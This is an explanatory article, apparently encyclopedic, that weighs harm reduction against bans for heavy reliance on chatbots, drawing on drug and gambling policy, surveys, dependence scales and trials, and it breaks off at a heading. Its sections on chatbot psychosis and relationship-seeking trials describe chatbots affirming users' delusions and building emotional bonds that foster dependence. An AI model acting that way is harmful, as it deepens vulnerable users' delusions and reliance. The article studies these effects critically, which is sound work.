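# Harm reduction for heavy reliance on chatbots

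## What is harm reduction, and why apply it to chatbots?

Harm reduction is policy and practice that lowers the damage done by a behaviour without making abstinence a condition of help. It began with services for people who inject drugs, and health workers have since applied it to alcohol, tobacco and gambling. In needle exchange, the standard example, staff give sterile syringes to people who inject heroin so that those who continue are less likely to catch HIV or hepatitis from a shared needle. In 2026 psychologists and psychiatrists proposed a similar approach to some of the dangers of chatbots, including both general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots such as Replika, which companies build or market for an ongoing social or romantic relationship.

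Some people rely heavily on chatbots, meaning that they often turn to one for needs or tasks they would otherwise handle alone or with other people. Heavy reliance may do no harm. A blind man who has a chatbot read him his post every morning relies on it heavily and is better off. The harder cases are those in which heavy reliance harms someone who cannot or does not want to give up the chatbot.

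Harm reduction differs from other ways a health service might respond to a risky habit. In drug policy, prevention usually means keeping people from starting. Treatment aims to end or control a disorder, and some programmes discharge patients who keep using. Abstinence is a goal that many people with drug problems set for themselves. A harm reduction service will help them reach it, but will also serve people who have tried to stop and failed, or who don't want to try. These categories overlap in practice. Methadone is both a treatment and a harm reduction measure, and writers on public health often use "preventing harm" to mean preventing the damage rather than the behaviour.

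### From HIV to a general approach

Parts of the approach are older than HIV. Doctors in New York began giving methadone to heroin users in the 1960s, and a drug users' union in Amsterdam started handing out clean syringes in 1984 because its members feared hepatitis B. HIV, which passes easily in the blood left in a used syringe, turned these scattered efforts into a movement. In Edinburgh, police and pharmacists had made syringes hard to get, so people there shared them rather than stop injecting. About half of the heroin users whom one general practice tested in the mid-1980s had HIV.

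In 1988 the British government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs concluded that HIV was a greater danger to individual and public health than drug misuse. Anyone who accepts that ranking has a reason to fund services that protect people who inject drugs from HIV, even if none of them stop injecting. Several European countries and Australia expanded needle exchange and methadone on roughly this reasoning. The United States Congress barred federal money for needle exchange the same year, and volunteers and local activists did much of the early American work.

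### What the drug measures achieve

Needle exchange is meant to prevent infection. Des Jarlais, Feelemyer and colleagues (2013), in *High coverage needle/syringe programs for people who inject drugs*, note that blood-borne infections have fallen alongside such programmes in many high-income countries. The size of the effect on HIV is less certain than its direction. A 2014 meta-analysis of twelve studies by Aspinall and colleagues put the reduction at about a third, though the margin of error just included no effect. Changes in behaviour are easier to detect. Kenya had no needle programmes in 2012, but by 2015 they reached more than 80% of the people surveyed who injected drugs. *Impact of scaling up harm reduction interventions on injecting risk behaviours* found that people who used the programmes had 69% lower odds of having shared a syringe at their last injection.

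Methadone is a long-acting opioid that holds off withdrawal, so patients have less need for street heroin. It is meant to reduce overdose deaths, and also infections, since patients swallow it instead of injecting it. A 2020 review of reviews, *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, gives pooled death rates of 36.1 per 1,000 person-years for people out of methadone treatment and 11.3 for people in it (a person-year is one person followed for one year). *Evaluating the effectiveness of concurrent opioid agonist treatment* cites a meta-analysis by Ma and colleagues of 16 studies on methadone and similar medicines. Untreated people died at 2.56 times the rate of people in treatment, and died of overdose at 8.10 times the rate. These figures compare people who stayed in treatment with people who did not, and those who stayed may have had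 steadier lives to begin with. Reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence on such medicines from very low to moderate, but the gap is large and recurs from study to study.

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose and restores breathing within minutes. Community programmes give it to people who use drugs, their families and the police. Fischer, Asher and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, pooled 41 studies with reported outcomes for 10,328 uses of the drug. Where programmes had trained people who use drugs, 98.3% of those who received a dose survived, compared with 92.4% where they had trained police.

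Those percentages measure survival after a dose, not deaths averted, since some of the survivors would have lived anyway. Many programmes also heard only from participants who came back for a refill. One Ohio county's health department gave out more than 10,000 cartons of naloxone in about two years. *Evaluation of a large-scale health department naloxone distribution program* reports a median of 28 overdose deaths a month there before the programme and 26 during it, a difference that could be due to chance.

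Supervised consumption sites also aim to prevent overdose deaths. People bring their own drugs and take them in front of trained staff, who step in if someone stops breathing. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at Canada's federally exempted sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024, with no reported deaths on site. Yet the two best-controlled studies in that review, which compared areas of British Columbia and Ontario with and without sites, found no significant difference in overdose deaths. Some studies of single cities found better results. One found about six fewer deaths a month in Edmonton after its sites opened, but it had no comparison group.

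The most likely explanation is that the sites reach too few people. Gariépy and colleagues cite an estimate that sites in Ontario cover less than 1% of the occasions when people there take drugs at risk of overdose, and most people who die of an overdose do so at home while using alone. A site can therefore protect nearly everyone who uses it without changing the province's death rate. Safeguards for chatbot users have the same limitation, because a helpful feature that only a few users open will have little effect overall.

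### Gambling and the population approach

Gambling policy adopted a public health approach later and from a different starting point. Clinicians looked for symptoms like those in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, such as preoccupation with gambling, failed attempts to stop, or gambling to escape other troubles. People with enough symptoms counted as "problem gamblers", and policy mostly meant treating them.

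*Charting a path towards a public health approach for gambling harm prevention* (Price, Hilbrecht and Billi, 2021) traces the change back to a 1990 New Zealand survey, whose second phase covered the harm gambling had done to people's finances, work and relationships. In 1999 Korn and Shaffer published a framework that covered gamblers at every level of risk and considered the benefits of gambling as well as the harms. New Zealand's 2003 Gambling Act recognised gambling as a public health issue and required harm minimisation and health promotion in addition to treatment.

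Much of the case for this population approach rests on what epidemiologists call the prevention paradox, in which most of a population's total harm can fall on the many people at low or moderate risk. In *Gambling and public health* (2019), Wardle, Reith and colleagues classed about 0.7% of British adults as problem gamblers and a further 1.1% as at moderate risk. They cite Australian research in which up to 85% of the harm from gambling came from people outside the "problem" category. Each of those people suffers less than a problem gambler, but there are far more of them.

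People also move between categories. In a British study of gamblers with bookmakers' loyalty cards, about one in three of those who scored below the "problem" level had a higher score a year later. A service that waits for a diagnosis will therefore reach some people late and never reach most of the others.

The alternative is to regulate the gambling product and its availability, with rules on advertising, stakes, machine design and opening hours. Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* that population-wide measures work best if governments apply them consistently. They also consider help for individuals essential.

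The rival approach is responsible gambling, which relies on informed gamblers to control themselves with tools that operators supply, such as voluntary limits on time and money. Its supporters consider gambling a legitimate pastime and think individuals should decide for themselves whether to gamble, with good information to guide them. The Lancet commission found that regulation in most places still rests on this idea, and objected that it draws attention away from the companies' conduct.

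Both approaches may use the same tool. A deposit limit belongs to responsible gambling when gamblers decide whether to set one, and to the population approach when the law sets one for everybody. Similarly, a company can offer reminders to take a break from a chatbot as an optional setting, or a legislature can require them.

### Three kinds of heavy reliance

"Heavy reliance" covers at least three different troubles, and a measure that suits one may be useless for another.

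Compulsive use is use that a person has trouble controlling and continues despite harm. For example, a student opens a chatbot at eleven at night to ask one question about an essay and is still talking to it at three. She misses a morning lecture for the third time that month, even though she promised herself after the second time that she would stop at midnight. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) similarly defines the problem as chatbot use that someone struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. The study's questionnaire is based on measures of problematic internet use and gaming disorder, whose criteria researchers had adapted from those for drug addiction and other disorders. This history does not make compulsive chatbot use an addiction. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews the research but does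 not propose a formal diagnosis.

Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot's company or comfort, with distress when it is unavailable. For example, a widower might spend half an hour each evening telling a companion chatbot about his day. He has no difficulty stopping, but when the service goes down for a weekend he cannot sleep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which includes craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. The widower might well not meet it, so any estimate of how many people are emotionally dependent on chatbots depends on the definition used.

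Cognitive reliance means handing thinking, writing or decisions to a chatbot. It becomes over-reliance when the person accepts errors or loses skills. For example, a letting agent has a chatbot draft all her letters to tenants, and after a year she sends one with the wrong notice period because she has stopped checking. She may have no fondness for the chatbot and never open it outside work. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) treats over-reliance as a cause of deskilling and discusses companionship separately.

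One person can have all three problems, but each needs a different remedy. A time limit might help the student, but it would do nothing for the letting agent, whose letters take a minute each, and a sudden cut-off is what hurts the widower. Existing questionnaires may not distinguish these problems well. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) observes that researchers have drawn their concepts and measures of AI dependence mainly from clinical frameworks, with less attention to everyday experience. Gambling research also started with clinical frameworks, and counting clinical cases left out much of the harm.

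### The case for harm reduction, and the case for a ban

The most direct proposal comes from *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026), an editorial in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* by two psychologists at Brunel University of London. It discusses people who develop delusions, or whose delusions get worse, during long and intense conversations with a chatbot. In the typical case they describe, the chatbot matches the user's tone, remembers personal details and does not dispute the user's beliefs, and the user grows more convinced. Nobody knows how often this happens, and no diagnostic manual lists it. For these reasons, and because so many people now use chatbots, Kumari and Otermans conclude that responses based on "restriction or alarm are unlikely to be effective or proportionate".

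Kumari and Otermans want developers to reduce false statements, make chatbots signal uncertainty, avoid overly affirming replies and set limits on emotional reliance. They also want developers to include explanations in the product of what a chatbot cannot do, and to have it direct people in danger to human help. They assign some responsibility to users, clinicians and policymakers, but more to developers, who control both the design and what users learn about it. Their position is closer to the population approach in gambling than to responsible gambling, although they warn against "premature or disproportionate regulation".

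Their argument from wide use is the weaker part, because they offer no evidence that restriction fails, and popularity alone does not show that it would. Smoking was common when Britain banned it in enclosed public places, and Wardle and colleagues cite that law as an example of the whole-population measures that often change behaviour most. A better reason for caution about restriction is that heavy use may reflect an unmet need, which would remain after someone took the chatbot away. Kumari and Otermans point out that loneliness and poor access to mental health care push people towards chatbots.

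In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) recommend that clinicians practise "pragmatic harm reduction" by setting structured limits on chatbot use, restoring sleep, reducing drug and alcohol use, and strengthening human support. They describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. She had been talking to a chatbot at length, and it had reassured her that she was not crazy, but she had also been short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants. In a case like this, a clinician can address the lack of sleep without first settling how much of the illness the chatbot caused. Olisaeloka and colleagues accept that an emerging illness may instead drive the heavy use.

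Both proposals concern psychosis, which is more acute than a student's lost sleep or a letting agent's lost skill. Applying them to ordinary heavy reliance is a further step. The case for letting people keep their chatbot is stronger with ordinary reliance, since more users will benefit from it, but the harm is harder to establish than a delusion or an overdose.

A public health approach can also support prohibition. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) compares companion chatbots with medical products. A new drug takes about nine years to reach the American market and a medical device about seven, because the maker must first show that it is safe and effective, while a companion chatbot can launch with no such test. The commentary lists three harms: missing safeguards around suicide and sexual content, designs that foster dependence, and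 the replacement of real friendships before a teenager has had many. Most laws and bills address one of these, whereas barring under-18s from companion chatbots, as the proposed federal GUARD Act would, addresses all three. Brookings compares such a ban to keeping a harmful medicine off the market.

In *From bans to recalls*, a Brookings policy brief, Bernstein (2026) argues that a ban on minors' access works like a product recall, because companies could bring their chatbots back once they had shown them to be safe. The case for harm reduction relies on a claim she disputes. Kumari and Otermans think safeguards may keep users by building trust, but Bernstein expects a company that makes its product less addictive to lose users to competitors that do not. She concludes that only a rule binding all companies will work. Neither side offers data on this. If she is right, harm reduction by developers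 will have to be required by law.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposes such bans. Its *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that a ban would cut young people off from support that a well-designed companion can give at any hour, and from a place to practise social skills. Bernstein answers that early research finds young people with weak social skills the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek out the company that would improve those skills. In a footnote, though, she cites a study of students who used Replika, 3% of whom reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. That result is self-reported and has no comparison group, but a ban that removed such help would do some harm.

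The two camps disagree less about age limits than their language suggests. Kumari and Otermans write about users in general and do not discuss minors. The Lancet commission recommends both enforced minimum ages for gambling and protections for adults who gamble, and a country could do the same for chatbots.

What teenagers do once a service shuts them out remains in dispute. Bernstein rejects laws that let parents give consent, partly because minors routinely get round parental controls. A ban would depend on age checks, which the same teenagers have the same reasons to evade. If most of them stop using chatbots, the ban does more good than any safeguard could. But if they move to services with fewer protections, the ban will have pushed them toward greater risk, as the syringe shortage in Edinburgh did to people who injected drugs.

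## How common is heavy reliance, and how is its harm measured?

A government deciding whether to restrict chatbots for everyone or focus on the worst-affected users needs to know, among other things, how many people rely on chatbots heavily and how much harm they suffer. Researchers know a fair amount about how many people turn to chatbots for comfort or advice, less about how many do so heavily, and very little about how many are harmed.

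### What surveys have counted

The best figures for British adults come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,028 people before a month-long trial. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants were the usual choice (68%), and only 5% used a companion chatbot. The sample matched the census, but everyone in it had agreed to talk to a chatbot each weekday for four weeks. People who dislike chatbots may have declined, which would make the true figures lower. The 4% who used AI this way daily come closest to heavy reliance, though that group would include someone who chats for five minutes a day.

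Estimates for other adults vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites two American samples of about 1,800 people, in which 24% and 35% had used a chatbot for mental health purposes. Among 499 Americans with a past or present mental health condition, 49% had. A review cited in the same article found estimates from 3% to 70%, and its overall estimate was about 27% of people who use AI. The share of all adults must be smaller.

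Much of the variation in estimates for teenagers comes from the wording of the question. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever gone to a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In November 2025, 19.2% said yes. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, gave students at English schools and colleges a list of sources of mental health support, from websites to specialist services, and asked which ones they had used in the past year. Only 2.7% reported using AI. The researchers think this method produced a lower figure than surveys that begin by asking how people use AI.

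NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He could truthfully answer yes to the American question but might not think to list ChatGPT as a source of mental health support. Timing also matters, because the English survey ran from February to May 2025 and use was growing. An earlier survey by McBain's team, with slightly different wording, had found 13.1%.

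The figure is much higher when the question is broader. The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. NPR reports that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Those who turned to AI in distress reported worse mental health. The foundation's head of research cautions that the data cannot show whether chatbots contributed to the distress or distress led pupils to use them.

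Few young Americans frequently ask a chatbot for mental health advice. Among those who had ever done so, McBain and colleagues found that 42.8% did so at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily. That is about 8% and 1% of everyone surveyed, and the 1% is based on roughly ten respondents. Daily use for any purpose is far more common. In a 2025 Pew survey, 28% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used a chatbot every day, but that includes brief uses such as checking a homework answer. None of these figures measures how many people have handed over thinking or decisions that they used to manage themselves.

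### What OpenAI has counted

Survey researchers depend on what people remember and admit, but companies can look at the conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three kinds of warning sign among people who used ChatGPT in a given week. The last column of the table below applies those rates to 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* does the same calculation for the first two signs.

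| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI defines unhealthy attachment narrowly. Its reviewers look for signs such as an exclusive bond with the chatbot at the expense of the person's relationships, well-being or obligations. A widower who talks to a chatbot for half an hour each evening would probably not qualify, which helps explain why OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is so far below the 4% of British adults who use AI daily for company or support.

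Other writers sometimes combine these categories. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) write in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that about 0.15% of users show signs of severe distress, including both suicidal thoughts and delusions. In OpenAI's post, that rate covers only suicidal planning, and possible psychosis or mania has a lower rate. Adding the three rates would also be a mistake, because some users show more than one sign.

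OpenAI's rates may be overestimates. Its software looks for rare cases among hundreds of millions of people, and the company warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of them. Suppose that 500 users in a million are planning suicide and the software catches 400 of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 1,000 people, such as novelists and people worried about a friend. OpenAI would then report a rate of 0.14%, nearly three times the true one, and most of the users it counted would not be planning suicide. OpenAI's post does not give the real error rates. The software also misses people, including anyone who never mentions their trouble to ChatGPT.

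These rates date from October 2025, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since. Its 2026 data cover general usage instead. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, over time. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests on consumer accounts, and that advice has overtaken writing. This suggests more personal use. But a few very active people can send a large share of the requests, and a rise in requests for advice doesn't show that anyone is worse off.

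### How dependence scales are built

To find out whether heavy users are in trouble, most researchers give them a questionnaire. Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, describe making one for Turkish undergraduates. They began with a model of addiction that a psychologist had first developed for gambling, and chose four things to measure:

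- how far AI dominates a student's thoughts and routines;
- how far the student relies on it in place of their own effort;
- whether they use it to cope with stress or change their mood;
- whether their studies or social life suffer.

They then wrote 36 statements, drawing on existing scales for internet, smartphone and gaming addiction, and cut 12 that eight experts found repetitive or unclear. One statement kept at this stage was "Life would feel unbearable without GAI tools in my daily routine" (GAI is generative AI). Students rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

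Isbulan and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of statements that the same people tend to agree with. They used answers from 429 students to drop six more statements, then checked with another 490 that the remaining 18 fell into the four expected groups. This shows that students answer related statements consistently, but not that a student with a high score is failing, ill or unhappy. To show that, researchers would have to compare the scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as exam marks, a clinical interview or a partner's account. Daily users scored higher than occasional ones on all four parts of the scale, but a student who uses AI every day will naturally agree that it is part of their routine.

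Many such scales now exist, and they do not all measure the same thing. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Most were surveys that questioned people once. Twenty sampled university students, and 17 came from China. Researchers often took a scale for social media, smartphone or computer addiction and changed the name of the product. One study borrowed seven items from a scale for addiction to fast food.

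Dagnino and colleagues then compared what each study set out to investigate with what its questions covered. Six studies treated the problem as emotional dependence, but four used questions about addiction and only one asked mainly about emotional attachment. Seven treated it as cognitive reliance, but only two measured it. Some scales combine different problems in a single score. One includes "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which concerns compulsive use, and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", which concerns attachment. It also includes a statement about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, which a person could agree with simply because ChatGPT is good at it.

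The mismatch limits what we can conclude from the results. Across these studies, people with higher scores on addiction-type scales were more often depressed, lonely or socially anxious. The pattern recurs often enough to take seriously. But researchers who survey people only once cannot tell whether the reliance or these problems came first, and if a score mixes several kinds of reliance, they cannot tell which kind is linked to depression. Dagnino and colleagues suggest that researchers look for impairment, loss of control or distress, and keep a separate category for reliance that helps people.

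Scales can also miss people who think they have a problem. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* reports on 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but even this group's overall scores fell on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the study. Their typical response was 2 on a four-point scale to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and 1 out of 5 to a statement that they could not bear to lose access.

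These young people mostly described cognitive reliance, such as handing over schoolwork and decisions, and losing skills. One programmer's coding had begun to "atrophy" because they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for company. They differed from the others in how often they used a chatbot, typically several times a day rather than several times a week, but not in session length. A questionnaire about craving and heartbreak was unlikely to describe them well.

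The 74 scored higher than the other participants on several items, so the scales may rank people in roughly the right order but set the threshold for dependence too high. Young people may also use "dependent" loosely, as someone might claim to be addicted to coffee. Asking them what they have lost would help settle this.

### Symptoms and harms in gambling research

Researchers have only begun to list the harms of chatbots. At a National Academy of Medicine panel, *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, in January 2026, the psychiatrist John Torous said that the field had neither a list of harms caused by AI nor methods for measuring them. He said that many researchers concentrate on suicide, but that less severe harms also need study. Torous later worked on a review by Diel and colleagues that covers 119 articles and lists 22 kinds of risk and harm drawn from the conceptual ones. The list includes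 false statements by chatbots and weak regulation alongside addiction and social withdrawal. A false statement is a hazard that becomes a harm when someone acts on it and, for example, loses money or misses a diagnosis.

Gambling researchers have worked on this problem for longer, and they use separate tools for symptoms and harms. The standard measure of symptoms is the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which Canadian researchers published in 2001. It has nine questions about the past year, including how often people bet more than they could afford to lose, went back to win money back, or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always". A total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 1 or 2 low risk. A few of the questions concern harm, such as money troubles at home, but the total mainly reflects the severity of someone's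 gambling problem, so two people with the same score may have been harmed in very different ways.

The Short Gambling Harm Screen measures the harms of gambling directly. Matthew Browne and colleagues in Australia drew up a checklist of 72 harms and published a ten-item version in 2018. People answer yes or no to items such as having less spending money, selling belongings, spending less time with people they care about and feeling ashamed. A person can report several of these harms without showing any sign of addiction.

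Counting harms gives shame the same weight as selling a car, so researchers also use disability weights, a method from the study of disease. The weights run from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Living for a year with a condition weighted at 0.2 is equivalent to losing a fifth of a healthy year. For a 2016 study in the state of Victoria, Browne and colleagues asked experts and members of the public to judge descriptions of harmed gamblers, for instance by how much of their life they would give up to avoid living that way. The weights averaged 0.13 for low-risk gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.44 for problem gamblers. Multiplying them by the number of people in each category produced the Australian estimate that 85% of the harm fell outside the problem category.

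Gamblers' families suffer as well. In 2017 Goodwin and colleagues, also in Australia, estimated that a typical problem gambler affects six other people, a moderate-risk gambler three and a low-risk gambler one. Researchers have since written harm questionnaires for relatives and friends.

Heavy chatbot use is less likely to leave a family unable to pay the rent, but it can still affect other people. One participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* disliked receiving messages that a friend had written with a chatbot and wanted "an actual human response". Others thought people they knew who relied on chatbots were neglecting their relationships. Dependence scales don't record these effects on others, because only the user fills them in.

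### Does most of the harm fall on moderate users?

The Victorian result is a case of the prevention paradox, which Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King disputed in 2017. They argued partly that some of the items are too trivial to count as harm. A man who loses £20 at the races has less spending money afterwards, but so does a man who spends £20 at the cinema. If researchers count the first man as harmed, and there are millions like him, the total will be large regardless of how many people lose their homes.

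Browne and Matthew Rockloff replied in 2018 with survey data on individual harms. Gamblers below the problem threshold accounted for most cases of many harms, including some serious ones. This weakens the criticism that the paradox consists only of trivial complaints. But the data still rely on gamblers' own judgement that gambling caused the harm, and the size of the effect still depends on how heavily the milder harms are weighted.

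An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A chatbot has one million users. Two per cent of them (20,000 people) suffer serious harm of 0.2 units each, or 4,000 units in total. Thirty per cent (300,000 people) suffer milder harm of 0.02 units each, or 6,000 units in total. The rest suffer none. The group with milder harm therefore accounts for 60 per cent of the total harm, although each of its members suffers one-tenth as much harm as a member of the serious group. The table shows the results of other ways of counting.

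| What counts as harm | Serious group (units) | Moderate group (units) | Moderate group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Half of the moderate group's harm | 4,000 | 3,000 | 43% |
| None of the moderate group's harm | 4,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Everything, plus harm to the serious group's families | 6,000 | 6,000 | 50% |

The last row assumes that each seriously harmed user has two relatives who lose 0.05 units each. If families are left out, the two groups tie when the milder harm weighs about 0.013 instead of 0.02. If a unit is a year of healthy life, those weights equal about five and seven days lost per year. Any panel of judges would find it hard to distinguish the two, so a claim that "most" of the harm falls on moderate users can easily depend on a weight that nobody can choose with confidence.

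The policy choice also depends on it. In the first row, a change to the chatbot that cut the moderate group's harm by a fifth would remove 1,200 units. A treatment programme would have to cut the serious group's harm by 30% to match that. If the moderate group's complaints do not count as harm, the same change inconveniences 300,000 people without helping them. The change might still be worth making, since the serious group uses the same chatbot and may benefit.

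Nobody yet knows which row is most accurate. Chatbot researchers have no agreed weights, and they cannot simply borrow those used for gambling, because a lost hour of sleep or a forgotten skill is harder to quantify than a debt.

### What a harm survey for chatbots would have to ask

A useful survey would start with a random sample of the whole population, including people who have never used a chatbot and people who have stopped. It would ask whether, in the past year, they had missed work or a class because they stayed up talking to a chatbot, cancelled plans with a friend to use one, or lost money or got the wrong treatment by following a chatbot's advice. It would also ask how upset they were when the service was down, and for how long. For each event reported, it would ask how often it happened and how bad it was, so that researchers could see how much the total changed when they left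 out trivial cases.

Some harms will go unreported because people haven't noticed them. The letting agent who no longer checks her letters does not know about the mistakes she has missed, and would say that the chatbot has done her no harm. To detect such harm, researchers would have to give people like her a letter with a planted error, or a task to do without help. Researchers should also question relatives separately, though they may know little. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

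A survey of harms should also ask about benefits, because a count of harms alone would make any popular product look bad. The answers offered affect the results here too. McBain and colleagues offered "very helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", and 91.7% chose one of the two favourable answers. Okechukwu and colleagues offered "helpful", "unhelpful" and "neither", and only 55.9% chose "helpful". The English students may have had worse experiences, but some of the gap probably arises because those with lukewarm views could choose "neither". Surveys would get a firmer result by asking more concrete questions, such as whether the chatbot had led the person to see a doctor or helped them get through a night when they felt unsafe.

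The hardest part of measuring harm is knowing what the person would have done otherwise. If a widower talks to a chatbot instead of phoning his sister each evening, he has lost something, even if he enjoys it, but he may have lost nothing if he would otherwise have watched television alone. Okechukwu and colleagues found that 92.1% of the students who used AI for mental health support had also used some other source in the past year. They read this as a sign that AI adds to other help rather than replacing it. But a student who saw a counsellor in March may still have asked ChatGPT in June instead of going back.

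A survey could ask people to recall the last time they talked to a chatbot because they were upset, and to say what they would have done if it had been unavailable. Many people will guess. To check their guesses, researchers need experiments that randomly assign which chatbot people use and how much they use it.

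## Does chatbot use cause emotional dependence?

Researchers have run several experiments on this question since 2025. They give good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people at least mildly more attached to it within a month. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier is newer and less consistent. No trial has assigned people to use a chatbot for hours a day, so the common claim that more time causes more dependence still rests on comparing people who chose how long to talk.

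### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported the first large trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were 40 years old on average, and almost three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a form of conversation and a type of topic. People typed, spoke to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, or spoke to a more expressive voice. Some could discuss whatever they liked, some received a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for), and the rest received an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence.

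The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. People assigned to type ended the month about 0.1 points more dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people assigned to use the expressive voice. People given personal topics ended about 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent.

Even these comparisons are not purely random, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot. People with the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with it, and people who typed spent 4.4. Someone who spends ten minutes a day is more unusual among the typists than among the speakers, so matching people on time means comparing somewhat different kinds of people.

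The trial's better-known finding concerns time spent with ChatGPT, which the researchers did not randomise. Participants who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on compulsive use and emotional dependence. The link with dependence was the strongest of the four (a regression coefficient of 0.10, against 0.03 for loneliness). Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely or dependent people were at the start, but this does not account for changes during the trial. If a participant's partner left her in the second week, for example, the separation could lead her to use ChatGPT more and also make her lonelier at the end of the month, even if ChatGPT did not add to her loneliness.

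The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly over the month across the nine groups. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

OpenAI published a companion study of everyday ChatGPT use, based on automated analysis of almost 40 million conversations. The Star's *Generative AI* (2025) presents the two studies together as showing that loneliness and dependence rise with the number of interactions. The usage study can't show whether the use or the loneliness comes first, because automated analysis can identify conversations in which people seek comfort but can't measure how lonely they would have been without ChatGPT.

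### Changing how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

The best evidence about cause comes from Kirk and colleagues, who altered the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour. This is behaviour that builds a bond with the user, such as claiming feelings, disclosing things about "itself" and showing signs of personal investment in the user.

The researchers first generated thousands of pairs of replies to the same messages, one reply warm and bond-building and the other formal and distant. They used these pairs to train a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to a language model's internal calculations as it wrote a reply. Adding the vector makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to produce five versions of Llama 3.1, from coldest to warmest.

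The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm or cold, because a participant can undo an instruction by asking for a different style. In a simulated test, such requests moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 2,028 British adults they had surveyed to one of the five versions. They also randomly assigned half to discuss their emotional lives and half to debate government policy, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants. Kirk and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of volunteers but did not randomly assign people between them.

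In this trial, "dose" means the strength of the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, or how warm it was, rather than hours of use. Hours were much the same for everyone, so a result about dose supports changing how a chatbot behaves but has no bearing on whether people should spend less time with it.

#### Liking and wanting

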